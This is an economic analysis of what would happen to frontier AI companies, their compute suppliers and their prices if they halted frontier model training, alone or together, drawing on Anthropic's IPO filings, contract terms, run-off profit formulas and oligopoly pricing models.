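Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX's AI division are much easier to leave. They are worth up to $120.5 billion and run into 2029, but either company can end them on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), gave the same notice period for the original, smaller deal. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, when all the capacity is running. In the third quarter, its research compute cost roughly $19 billion to $29 billion at an annual rate, so leaving SpaceX would save more than that. Anthropic would pay about $9 billion during the 90 days' notice.

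About half of Anthropic's total commitments are payments on leases that hadn't started by the end of September. AIStockWire says that Anthropic can terminate some of these leases and that others depend on conditions such as the landlord obtaining finance or permits. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that Anthropic tries to reserve buildings early and commit to the more expensive chips later. If it halted frontier training, it could avoid ordering some of those chips, but it might still have to pay for the buildings. Its chip leases from Broadcom last five years, while some of its power and data-centre agreements last 20, with payments that rise annually and no limit on the fuel costs it has to cover.

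Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for chip rent, which lets Anthropic postpone payment, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, so $10 billion of postponed rent would grow to about $13 billion in three years.

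Much less is known about resale. Zinner's account of the contracts doesn't mention any right to rent spare capacity to others, and Rijo notes that Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it published. OpenAI's terms are even less clear, since AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for $688 billion of the company's contracts, or 94% of the total.

### Whether a forecasting error could bankrupt a company

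Amodei's bankruptcy argument starts from Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If revenue grew tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could then commit to buying $1 trillion of computing a year from that point, or $5 trillion over five years. If revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion, leaving the company $750 billion a year short. If the tenfold growth came a year late, the company would fall about $600 billion short during 2028 before its revenue caught up.

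Amodei's claim that even $800 billion of revenue wouldn't save the company seems too strong, because investors might well lend it the other $200 billion. His argument is much more convincing for larger shortfalls, since no company has ever raised close to $600 billion in a year.

This is why he orders less than his own forecasts of AI progress would justify. EconoTimes reports that he plans for growth near the 10th percentile, so he expects to do better about nine times out of ten. A halt could still cause trouble, because a company that stopped improving its models might grow more slowly than even a cautious forecast that assumed continued training.

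Nesov is less worried about excess orders. He suggested in the spring of 2026 that AI companies might need only about two years' notice to cancel unwanted construction cheaply, and one year's notice to delay it at a manageable cost. Builders can often preserve a half-finished site and resume work later. He added that this works only if contracts are flexible enough.

Anthropic's published commitments show how much depends on whether a company can leave its contracts early. Suppose Anthropic had halted at the end of September 2026 and its revenue had stayed at $68 billion a year. If it could leave every contract after two years, it would owe at most about $190 billion, which it could cover from sales and savings. If it could cancel nothing, it would owe $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Revenue of about $290 billion over that period, plus savings, would give it roughly $420 billion, so it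 would run out of money even before paying its staff.

Four kinds of contract terms would determine which outcome was closer to the truth.

| Contract term | Favors Nesov | Favors Amodei | Anthropic's known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | The customer can leave after giving notice | The customer can leave only if the supplier breaks the contract | 90 days' notice for SpaceX; serious breach for Google and Amazon |
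| Unfinished capacity | The customer can cancel machines that the supplier hasn't installed yet | The customer must take them when they are ready | Anthropic can cancel what Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Delay | Minimum payments move back along with the deliveries | Minimum payments stay on the original schedule | Notes can postpone some Broadcom rent, with interest |
| Resale | The customer can rent its capacity to anyone | Only the customer can use it | None reported |

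The known terms of Anthropic's contracts mostly support Amodei. AIStockWire classifies two thirds of the value in its tally as non-cancelable, and even Nesov's two years' notice wouldn't release Anthropic from its minimum commitments to Google and Amazon. The SpaceX agreements, however, are more flexible than Nesov's rule requires.

The written terms may also matter less in a crisis. Zinner points out that a right to payment doesn't guarantee that the customer will have the money. A supplier might accept smaller or later payments if the customer would otherwise go bankrupt. It would have much less reason to accept them from a company that had halted training by choice and still had $130 billion in the bank.

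### How the cost moves to suppliers and lenders

When an AI company cancels capacity, its supplier still owns the machines. Suppose the supplier in Amodei's example spends $40 billion a year on the half of the capacity used for research, including the cost of the chips and buildings, and charges $50 billion for it. If the AI company cancels that half, its profit rises by $50 billion. The supplier saves perhaps $5 billion on electricity but goes from a $10 billion profit to a $35 billion loss, so together the two companies are only $5 billion better off.

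If the supplier hasn't bought the machines yet, however, it avoids spending nearly all of the $40 billion and loses only the $10 billion profit it had expected. Two years' notice is valuable mainly because it lets companies avoid building capacity they don't need. After construction, a flexible contract mostly determines who takes the loss, and Nesov himself noted that flexibility partly moves the problem from AI companies to their suppliers.

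Some suppliers have already raised money to fulfil these contracts. Oracle is funding its work for OpenAI with share and bond sales and financing from its vendors, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that Oracle raised $20 billion in November, announced that the contract was fully funded and denied any media reports to the contrary. Oracle therefore has the money to build the data centres, but it would still have to pay its bondholders if OpenAI stopped paying for them.

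Amazon is less dependent on any one customer, but Anthropic's $110 billion minimum is about 19% of the future sales Amazon's cloud business has under contract.

After a halt, chipmakers would sell fewer new chips, and Broadcom might also hold billions of dollars of notes from a customer that couldn't repay them. Broadcom may also be exposed through a $36 billion debt deal that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have reportedly been arranging. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a plan for a separate company to borrow money, buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would support the safer portions of the debt by guaranteeing some of the chips' future value. If many AI companies gave up similar chips at once, the chips would probably lose value just when lenders needed to sell them.

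A chip lessor needs customers for about five years to recover its investment, but a gas plant built for one data centre may need someone to buy its electricity for 20. Global Data Center Hub argues that developers can finance these plants only because Anthropic has promised to keep paying. Other customers might buy the electricity if the plant could connect to the public grid, but perhaps not at the same price.

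The losses could also hurt the AI company. Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion in further financing, subject partly to revenue targets. Zinner says Google can defer the money tied to those targets if Anthropic misses them. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A company that stopped growing after a halt could lose access to such financing while still paying for unused machines.

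Suppliers would lose much less if they could rent the machines to another AI company. SpaceX, for example, rents computing to Anthropic while training its own Grok models. In late 2026 Anthropic was paying extra for machines at short notice, so if a single company halted, it might find rivals eager to rent its spare capacity. If every frontier company halted together, none would need the machines for training, and suppliers would have to find other uses for them or lower their prices.

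## What happens to a company that stops alone

A company that halts alone could probably rent its spare machines to rivals, who would use them to train models and win over its customers. Its profit would then depend on how long its customers stay and how much they still pay.

### The first two years

At first, the company's costs fall and little else changes. It stops paying for experiments, though contracts may keep much of its computing bill in place, and its models are as good as before. When a rival releases a clearly better model, as happened to GPT-5 after about four months, some customers move their work within days and others stay but ask for a discount.

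The models also go out of date, because their training data doesn't cover newer events or software. The company can partly make up for this with web searches and small updates. But many of its researchers will want to keep working on frontier models, and they will have to join a rival to do it. After a year or two, the company might be unable to restart training even if it had the money.

Patel thinks a company that stops frontier training alone would be profitable for only about two months, and Amodei also expects it to fall behind. Anthropic's prospectus contains a similar warning. According to Mowshowitz, the company's main plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The warning is partly a formality, because companies have to list their risks in a prospectus.

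Patel gave no evidence for the two months, and the figure seems too low for a company with high margins. If serving costs are 15% of revenue, as they were at Anthropic in early 2026, prices would have to fall by 85% to wipe out the gross profit. At OpenAI's estimated 30% margin in late 2025, a 30% price cut would do so.

### How much an old model could still earn

Run-off profit is the total gross profit a company earns from its existing models after it stops training. Suppose gross profit starts at G a month and halves every h months. The total is then

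run-off profit = Gh / ln 2, or about 1.44 × Gh

The table applies this formula to two companies. The first makes $0.5 billion a month, about what OpenAI made while GPT-5 was its leading model. The second makes $4.5 billion, roughly Anthropic's gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 if its margin was 80%.

| Half-life of gross profit | Run-off profit, starting at $0.5 billion a month | Run-off profit, starting at $4.5 billion a month |
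|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $1.4 billion | $13 billion |
| 6 months | $4.3 billion | $39 billion |
| 1 year | $8.7 billion | $78 billion |
| 2 years | $17 billion | $156 billion |

These totals don't include the cost of unused computing capacity. If Anthropic could neither cancel nor resell the capacity it had ordered, it would pay $50 billion or more a year for machines it didn't need. If the half-life were six months, its entire run-off profit wouldn't cover the first year's payments.

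The totals also leave out staff, marketing and administration. If these cost a fixed amount F each month, the company should close once its gross profit falls to F, and its total profit by then is

(h / ln 2) × (G − F − F ln(G/F))

Suppose a company stops training when its gross profit is $0.5 billion a month, and that profit then halves every six months. If it also has fixed costs of $0.2 billion a month, it closes after about eight months with a total profit of $1 billion, compared with $4.3 billion if it had no fixed costs. In late 2025, OpenAI's costs of this kind were slightly larger than its gross profit, so it would have made no profit after stopping unless it cut them.

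A company that keeps training can eventually earn more in total than one that halts. Suppose the company that keeps training has to spend half its gross profit on research to keep that profit steady. Ignoring other costs, it moves ahead in total earnings after about 2.3 times as long as the halted company's profit takes to halve. That is about 14 months if the halted company's profit halves every six months, and about four and a half years if it halves every two years.

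The half-life, h, depends on prices as well as on how many customers leave. If a company charges $100 for work that costs it $15, halving the price cuts its gross profit from $85 to $35, even if every customer stays. Market growth lengthens h. A company whose market share halves every six months, in a market that doubles every year, loses only half its revenue in a year.

Nobody has measured h for a frontier company, because none has tried to rely on its old models while rivals kept training new ones. The evidence on how customers behave and how quickly cheaper models catch up is indirect.

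### How quickly customers move

Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move tasks between them when a new release changes which model does each task best. These customers can leave one supplier without negotiating a new contract or running a security review, because they have already done both with the other.

Usage probably shifts fastest on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. In one week of August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third there by tokens processed, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's traffic later rose from 13.3% to 34.8%, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic缓存降价拖累增速 企业份额反超OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese summary of investment research that attributes the rise to price cuts. But OpenRouter's users have chosen a service designed for switching, and tokens are a poor measure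 of spending.

Business accounts change more slowly. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to Ramp data cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). CFi.CN, also citing Ramp, says that Anthropic has now led for six months and has 44.8% of paying US businesses. It kept that lead through a summer when its models ranked well down OpenRouter's list. Businesses seem to keep their accounts open but change how much they use them, so a company that halted training might lose most of its revenue long before it lost most of its customers.

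Long contracts would protect only a small part of that revenue. Sacra reports that Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted future sales at the end of September, up from $10.8 billion in June. That is less than two and a half months of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company also depends on a fairly small number of large buyers. Rijo counts about 250 customers that each spent more than $10 million in the previous 12 months, and Sacra says the five largest brought in about a quarter of revenue. Customers that large can afford to have engineers compare models every month.

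PitchBook (2026) makes the best case for a long half-life. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of 6 to 12 months, but argues that switching costs last longer. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which many companies have built into the systems they use to test and release software. Replacing it would mean changing those systems and repeating compliance checks.

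This protects the tool better than the model inside it. Cursor, a rival programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's users could keep using the same program while its maker paid less to Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that halted training could likewise put someone else's model in its own tool, but it would then earn a software company's margins.

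Customers can also leave for reasons unrelated to model quality. Spellbook, which makes contract review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to Forbes reporting cited by Sacra. A company that stopped frontier training would be tempted to replace lost sales by launching more products like that, which might drive away more of the businesses that build on its models.

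Large companies and ordinary consumers would probably be the slowest to leave. Amodei told Patel that big companies adopt new AI tools many months later than start-ups because they need legal and security reviews. Those reviews would also make them slower to leave if they had no second supplier. He also said that making a chatbot smarter no longer helps the average consumer very much. If he's right, OpenAI's consumer business could last for years on an old model, but it would be much less profitable than Anthropic's sales to businesses because many of its users pay nothing.

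### When open-weight models catch up

A company that halts frontier training also has to compete with open-weight models. Once an open-weight model matches the company's best model, competing hosts can sell access to similar capabilities at a price close to the cost of running the open-weight model.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match proprietary ones. For each major open-weight release, he looked up its score on an index that combines many tests, then found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high. Several leading releases were two to six months behind at launch. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

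The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by December 3 it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A halted company would therefore have about three more months before open-weight models caught up for customers who refuse to use Chinese models. Some of those customers would accept a Chinese model running on American machines, though. Fireworks already offers Kimi K3 that way and promises not to keep customers' data.

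Other estimates put the lag a little higher. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be closer to what customers experience.

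Open-weight models can push prices down before they match the frontier, because much of the work that customers pay for doesn't need the best model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price. It says either kind of model will do for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. The analyst Patience (2026) writes in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". Customers who stay with a halted company can still hurt it by using the lower price to ask for a discount.

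Frontier companies have so far escaped falling prices by moving on to harder tasks. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, describes a market in which the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while the price of a task collapses once an open model can do it. A company that stopped frontier training would still lose its older tasks to cheap competitors but would have no new ones to replace them.

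Distillation makes catching up easier. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains a cheaper model to imitate the answers. The developer needs only access to the stronger model, not its parameters, and may be a paying customer. According to Huxiu's *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* (2026), Anthropic has deliberately limited its revenue from distillation.

If a company halted training alone, its model would stop improving while others copied it. Its managers would also have less reason to turn away distillers' money, because they would have no later models to protect. Selling to distillers would increase sales for a few months, but it would probably make the company's other products lose value faster. Blocking distillers completely wouldn't help much, because they could learn from the newer models of rivals that kept training.

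### Anthropic's slow quarter

The third quarter of 2026 is the closest thing to a test of how a frontier company's sales respond when its models fall behind. Anthropic's revenue growth dropped from 144% to 47%, and most of the remaining growth seems to have come early. Blodget (2026) estimated in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* that monthly revenue barely rose between July and September. Sacra's figures roughly agree. Its July estimate works out to $5.4 billion a month, which leaves an average of about $5.8 billion for August and September.

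Mowshowitz mainly blames the weakness of Claude models relative to OpenAI's, and Huxiu also points to a model OpenAI released in July. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's Fable model had problems over data retention, and that some people think AI use drops over the summer.

Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may have forced Anthropic to charge less, but its lower prices explain little of the slowdown. Without the $600 million that Anthropic says it lost to lower prices and discounts, its revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. CFi.CN calls price cuts the main cause and puts the loss at nearly $40 billion a year, which is far too high to fit Anthropic's figure. CFi.CN says the cuts began in September, and even if Anthropic lost the whole $600 million that month, the loss would come to only about $7 billion a year.

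Much of the slowdown may have come from a few very large customers. Sacra says the five largest accounted for about 25% of revenue over the first nine months but only 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. If the top five were the same customers throughout, and their share was the same in the first and second quarters, their spending rose by only about 6% in the third quarter, while everyone else's rose by more than 60%. Huxiu says that Meta and Microsoft, both important customers, had begun to use their own AI tools more. The pattern was similar across the wider market. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that spending by the heaviest AI spenders peaked in July, based on Ramp's records of more than 85,000 American businesses.

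If that was the main cause, the quarter is weaker evidence about the quality of Anthropic's models than Mowshowitz thinks. A large technology company that builds its own tools might have cut its spending even if Claude had still been the best model available.

The recovery is just as hard to interpret. CFi.CN reports that customers used 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens a day in October as in the third quarter, after Anthropic cut its list prices by 20% and its charge for stored text by 60%. Those cuts would lower a customer's bill by about 37% for the pattern of programming use described earlier. But Raschka dates the release of Claude Fable 5.1 to the start of September, so customers got lower prices and a better model in the same month, and a company that had halted training could have offered only the lower prices.

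Even in this bad quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half, which is some evidence against a half-life of two months. The evidence is fairly weak, because the market was growing quickly and customers expected a better Claude, which they would not expect after a halt.

For business customers who pay by usage, a half-life of six months to a year seems a reasonable guess. Open-weight models would match the company's best model after three to ten months. Businesses would take some time to switch, but they would negotiate lower prices long before they left. Consumer subscriptions would probably last longer. On that guess, Anthropic's run-off profit would be roughly $40 billion to $80 billion before subtracting unused computing and other costs, and might be nothing afterward.

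### Companies that left the frontier

Inflection and Character.AI both gave up frontier training in 2024, but neither was living on a large, profitable business when it stopped.

Inflection made a free chatbot called Pi and had raised $1.3 billion in 2023, much of it to pay for computing. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its roughly 70 employees, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection then switched to selling AI software to businesses, and its new chief executive later said it would no longer compete to build frontier models. Because Inflection had little revenue to lose, we can't learn from its history how fast customers leave a company that stops frontier training. Losing nearly all its researchers at once would also have made it very difficult to continue that training, whatever its finances.

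Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, is a slightly better test. In August 2024, Google hired its founders and some of its researchers and licensed its technology, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Character.AI stopped training large models from scratch and began building on other companies' open-weight models. In mid-2025, the company put its annualized revenue at about $30 million and expected it to keep growing.

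Character.AI's customers were paying for entertainment, so they may not have cared whether it had the best model for programming or mathematics. Open-weight models also kept improving, so the company could improve its product without paying for frontier research. A company in a full halt wouldn't have that advantage if it relied only on its own ageing models, though it could adopt someone else's.

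Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), but giving up frontier training may have had little to do with it. Families had sued the company over harm to children, including suicides. In late 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters and lost part of its audience. It also had many users who paid nothing. Any of these problems could have ruined the company even if it had kept training its own frontier models.

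What happened at both companies suggests that a company is likely to halt frontier training and lose its researchers at about the same time. The researchers were much of what Microsoft and Google wanted, and after they left, hardly anyone remained to train a frontier model.

### When stopping alone could make sense

A company might have to stop because it has run out of money. If its research costs more than its gross profit and nobody will lend it the difference, it must halt training or go bankrupt. Even a short run-off would then be better than none, because it would pay some of the company's debts or give it time to become a different kind of business, as Inflection did.

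A planned sale is another good reason to stop training alone, especially if the buyer already has frontier models and mostly wants the researchers or the customers. Timing matters a lot because a model's value falls quickly once rivals pass it, and researchers may leave during negotiations. Inflection reached its agreement with Microsoft less than two weeks after releasing a new model.

A company could also stop if it had customers that its rivals couldn't easily reach. A hospital or a defence ministry might spend a year approving a model and prefer that it didn't change. Amodei told Patel that models from different companies are good at different things, so some customers might keep an older model that suited their work. These markets may be too small for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech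 models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Frontier companies are unlikely to compete for that market because there is almost no money in it.

Some writers on AI forums suggest that AI companies could make more money by keeping their best models to themselves and using them for something like financial trading. A company that stopped training could try this, but it would lose its advantage once other traders had equally good models. That would take a few months at most if they could buy a better model from a rival that had kept training.

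## What happens to prices and profits if every company stops

If every frontier company stops at the same time, none of them has to worry that a rival will release a better model. Some writers on AI forums conclude that the need to keep up is a problem for each company but not for the industry. One argued in the spring of 2026 that if nobody could pay for the next generation of models, companies would keep selling the current one at a profit. Eventually, the writer argued, they would earn enough to start improving it again, at a pace that let each new model recover its cost.

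### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if companies make money by serving existing models. Anthropic clearly did in 2026, while OpenAI had little or nothing left after its other running costs.

It also assumes that a shortage of investment would stop every company, which is unlikely. Google and Anthropic could keep training without new investors, and better methods would let other companies improve their models on smaller budgets. A shortage would therefore probably shrink training budgets rather than end training entirely, unless governments or the companies themselves arranged a full halt.

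Customers would have to keep paying for models that no longer improved. That seems likely for several years, because many businesses are still working out what to do with the models they have. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect AI to become an essential part of most office work and enormously valuable to customers, but they doubt that companies selling access to models can keep much of that value.

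The weakest assumption is that prices would hold. The forum writer inferred high profits from the gap between frontier companies' prices and those of independent hosts running DeepSeek's model. But the hosts would keep selling after a halt, so the gap also indicates roughly how far prices could fall.

### Why models would become more alike

Research spending keeps the best models ahead of cheaper substitutes. Suppose an open-weight developer always takes six months to match the leading companies' models. As long as those companies keep improving their models, customers who want the best one have to pay them for it. If they stop, the open-weight developer catches up six months later, and those customers can buy the same quality for less.

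The blogger thomaaaskirk, in *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, argues that even a slowdown could have this effect. Software companies earn high margins because customers find it hard to leave, whereas AI users can often switch models by changing one setting, and distillation gives them cheaper models to switch to. Prices would then fall towards the cost of inference, and Anthropic might have a profit margin closer to Walmart's 3% than to Microsoft's 43%. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a 3% margin would mean a profit of about $2 billion a year.

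Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, defends the high valuations of AI companies but cites estimates that the price of any given level of capability falls 10-fold to 13-fold a year. He thinks a company can still prosper by staying ahead, but a company that halts training has given that up. If its prices fell tenfold in a year, its customers would have to use ten times as much to keep its revenue steady. Prices might fall more slowly after a halt, because some of the current decline comes from new, smaller models that match older, larger ones.

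Prices and profits depend heavily on whether companies behind the frontier also stop training. If every developer stopped on the same day, today's differences in quality would last, and so might the prices they support. If only the frontier companies stopped, the others could catch up.

### Two models of competition

Economists' two standard models of competition between a few firms predict very different prices and profits in this case. Suppose three companies sell an identical AI service that costs $20 a unit to serve. Nobody will buy it at $100, but each dollar cut from that price sells another million units.

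In Cournot competition, each company chooses how much capacity to build, and the price settles at the level where all of that capacity sells. Each of the three companies builds enough for 20 million units. The price is then $40, and each company makes a gross profit of $400 million. None of them would gain by building more. If one company added another million units, the price would fall to $39, and the company would make $19 million on the new units but lose $20 million on the old ones.

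In Bertrand competition, each company sets a price and serves everyone who wants to buy. A company that cuts its price from $40 to $39 wins the whole market of 61 million units and makes almost $1.2 billion. Its rivals then cut to $38, and the companies keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $20 and nobody makes any gross profit.

| Number of companies | Cournot price | Cournot gross margin | Combined Cournot gross profit | Bertrand price |
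|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 67% | $1.6 billion | $60 |
| 2 | $47 | 57% | $1.4 billion | $20 |
| 3 | $40 | 50% | $1.2 billion | $20 |
| 10 | $27 | 27% | $0.5 billion | $20 |

Whether the Cournot or Bertrand model applies depends largely on spare capacity. A company whose machines are all busy has little reason to cut its price, because it can't serve the extra customers a lower price would attract. Halting research leaves a lot of machines idle, which gives companies a strong reason to cut prices and pushes the industry from Cournot towards Bertrand.

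Contracts that the companies can't cancel make this worse. Suppose each of the three also rents enough machines for another 20 million units, uses them for research, and breaks even. If it could cancel those rentals after a halt, it would make $400 million. If it has to keep paying for them, extra sales cost it nothing, and the Cournot price falls to $25. Each company then sells 25 million units for $625 million but owes $800 million for machines. It goes from breaking even to losing $175 million, even without a Bertrand price war.

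### Which model fits the AI market

Amodei compared AI with cloud computing because he expects something like a Cournot equilibrium, in which margins stay above zero, he told Patel. He thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, even in which kinds of programming each does best. If he is right, AI companies should find it easier to avoid a price war than cloud companies do.

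Narayanan and Kapur explain cloud companies' profits differently. They say providers escaped low margins by making it hard for customers to leave, through fees for moving data out, spending commitments, and extra services that customers build into their own systems. If they're right, high entry costs alone wouldn't protect AI companies' profits. They point out that railways, telecom networks and airlines also needed huge investments, and that most of the profit went to other businesses. Airlines typically keep 2% to 4% of their revenue as profit.

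They think selling access to models fits the Bertrand model unusually well because at least three companies offer similar quality, hundreds of public tests make the similarity obvious, and customers can switch easily. They expect the companies' costs to become even more alike once training slows and inference makes up most of their spending.

| Feature of the market | Effect on prices today | Likely effect of a collective halt |
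|---|---|---|
| Scarce computing | Supports them, as in Cournot competition | Weakens as research machines become free |
| Differences between models | Support them | Shrink as cheaper developers catch up |
| Low switching costs | Lower them, as in Bertrand competition | Stay low unless companies make leaving harder |
| Open-weight supply | Limits what others can charge | Becomes a closer substitute |

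Open-weight models limit prices mainly because customers can credibly threaten to switch to them, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey. If an open-weight model costs a customer $30 and a frontier model is worth $40 more to that customer, the frontier company can charge up to $70. Once the difference in quality disappears, it can charge no more than $30.

Models differ more than their token prices suggest, though. PitchBook estimates that a typical business task costs about $2.56 to complete with Claude Opus 4.8 and $5.83 with the model that has the lowest token price, because cheap models fail more often. A halt wouldn't remove that advantage immediately, but developers of cheaper models could keep improving reliability until the advantage was gone.

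### The price war of 2026

AI companies cut prices sharply in 2026 while still improving their models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was considering cuts in case Anthropic made them. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that at the end of July, OpenAI lowered the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, by about 80% and of the mid-range model by 20%, but didn't change the price of the most powerful one.

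The largest cut came where open-weight competition was strongest. Woolf (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that without that cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's model on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Prices for the better models soon fell too. In June, OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the end of September, it charged $2 and $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model.

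This looks like Bertrand competition, and it happened even though Anthropic was so short of machines that it was renting them at high prices. But lower prices don't necessarily mean lower margins. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 took less computing to serve than Opus 5 and that the price reflected this.

Woolf cites data from Vercel, which routes developers' requests to many models, showing that customers also spent more in total, even though the average price of a token had fallen to 43% of its April level. He attributes the increase to models getting better faster than they were getting cheaper. After a halt, models would still get cheaper and some customers would use more AI as a result, but there would be no new abilities to attract them.

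### How far prices can fall before the savings disappear

The company in Amodei's example has $150 billion of revenue. Its profit would rise from $50 billion to $100 billion if it stopped frontier training and could cancel its research machines. The table shows what happens if prices then fall and the cost of serving each token stays the same.

| Fall in prices | Profit if usage stays the same | Usage needed to keep the original $50 billion profit |
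|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | Half as much |
| One third | $50 billion | The same |
| One half | $25 billion | Twice as much |
| 60% | $10 billion | Five times as much |
| Two thirds | 0 | No amount would be enough |

A price cut of one third uses up all the company's savings from halting. More generally, if usage doesn't change, prices can fall by the share of revenue the company used to spend on research before those savings are gone. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, that share was 60%. If it could have avoided all its research costs, a 55% price cut would have reduced its profit to zero, and a 60% cut would have returned it to roughly the small loss it actually made. If contracts had kept half of its research costs in place, a 30% cut would have used up the savings.

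OpenAI has much less room to cut prices. Without research spending, it would have made a profit of at most $1.8 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so an 18% price cut would have eliminated all of it.

Falling serving costs would help companies keep their margins as prices fall, but their profits could still shrink. If prices and serving costs both fell to 43% of their old level, the company in Amodei's example would keep its gross margin of two thirds, but at the same usage its profit would be $43 billion, less than the $50 billion it made while still doing research.

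### If some companies or countries keep training

If some developers stayed outside the halt, the halted companies would first face falling prices and then start losing customers to better models. How long the first period lasts depends on how far behind the outsiders are. Suppose a halted company makes $4.5 billion of gross profit a month, and the outsiders need six months to catch up. If its prices somehow held until then, it would earn $27 billion. If its gross profit then halved every six months, it would earn another $39 billion, which is as much as a company that stopped alone would earn in total.

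Chinese developers are the most obvious outsiders. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes customers from Silicon Valley to Europe moving to cheaper models from Moonshot and DeepSeek. If only American companies halted, these rivals could take the cheapest work first and the rest once their models improved. They might take longer to catch up than they do now, because they would have no newer American models to copy.

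thomaaaskirk thinks the US government is already slowing down the public frontier, citing export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. If so, American companies could face some of this pressure without having agreed to a halt. Anthropic has said it won't slow down by itself; Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that pacing has to apply across the industry.

An American company that stayed out of a halt could do just as much damage. Meta released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026 and published the parameters of another model three days later. According to Patience, Meta makes no money directly from either. PitchBook says Meta can afford to price AI near or below cost because it earns its money from advertising. If Meta kept improving its models during a halt, it could push prices below what OpenAI or Anthropic would need to survive.

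Some customers wouldn't switch to models from countries that hadn't joined the halt. Governments can refuse to buy foreign models, and banks may not be allowed to use them. A government that enforced a halt at home could also ban the sale of models from those countries, which would protect prices but leave its own businesses with worse AI than their foreign competitors.

### Other ways to earn money after a halt

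Better products are probably the most promising source of profit. Narayanan and Kapur note that business software has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, because a customer's records and habits become tied to it. AI companies are trying to do the same. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an agent meant to work more like a colleague than a tool. After a year with a team, an agent will have accumulated information about the team's work that a rival's agent would have to gather, even if both run on equally good models.

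An unchanging model might even suit some customers. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users who had grown attached to it complained until the company brought it back.

But OpenAI and Anthropic would be competing with established software companies. Microsoft can include an AI assistant in office software that a business already buys, so the assistant seems free. Some AI companies hope to keep more of the value they create by charging for results, such as a fee for each support ticket resolved. Narayanan and Kapur think this is unlikely to happen soon because results are hard to measure. Customers could put several complaints into one ticket, and the AI company could close tickets without fixing anything.

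Advertising could work fairly well under a halt, since most people who use a free chatbot don't need the best model. To cover the cost of its free users, OpenAI would have to roughly double its projected ad revenue per user or halve the cost of serving each one, and neither would require a new frontier model.

Engineers could also keep making inference cheaper, but companies would have to pass much of the saving on to customers. If all three companies in the earlier example cut their serving cost from $20 to $10, the Cournot price would fall from $40 to $32.50 and each company's gross profit would rise from $400 million to about $506 million. In Bertrand competition, the price would fall to $10 and they would gain nothing, but a company that kept its method secret could charge just under $20, take the whole market and make about $800 million.

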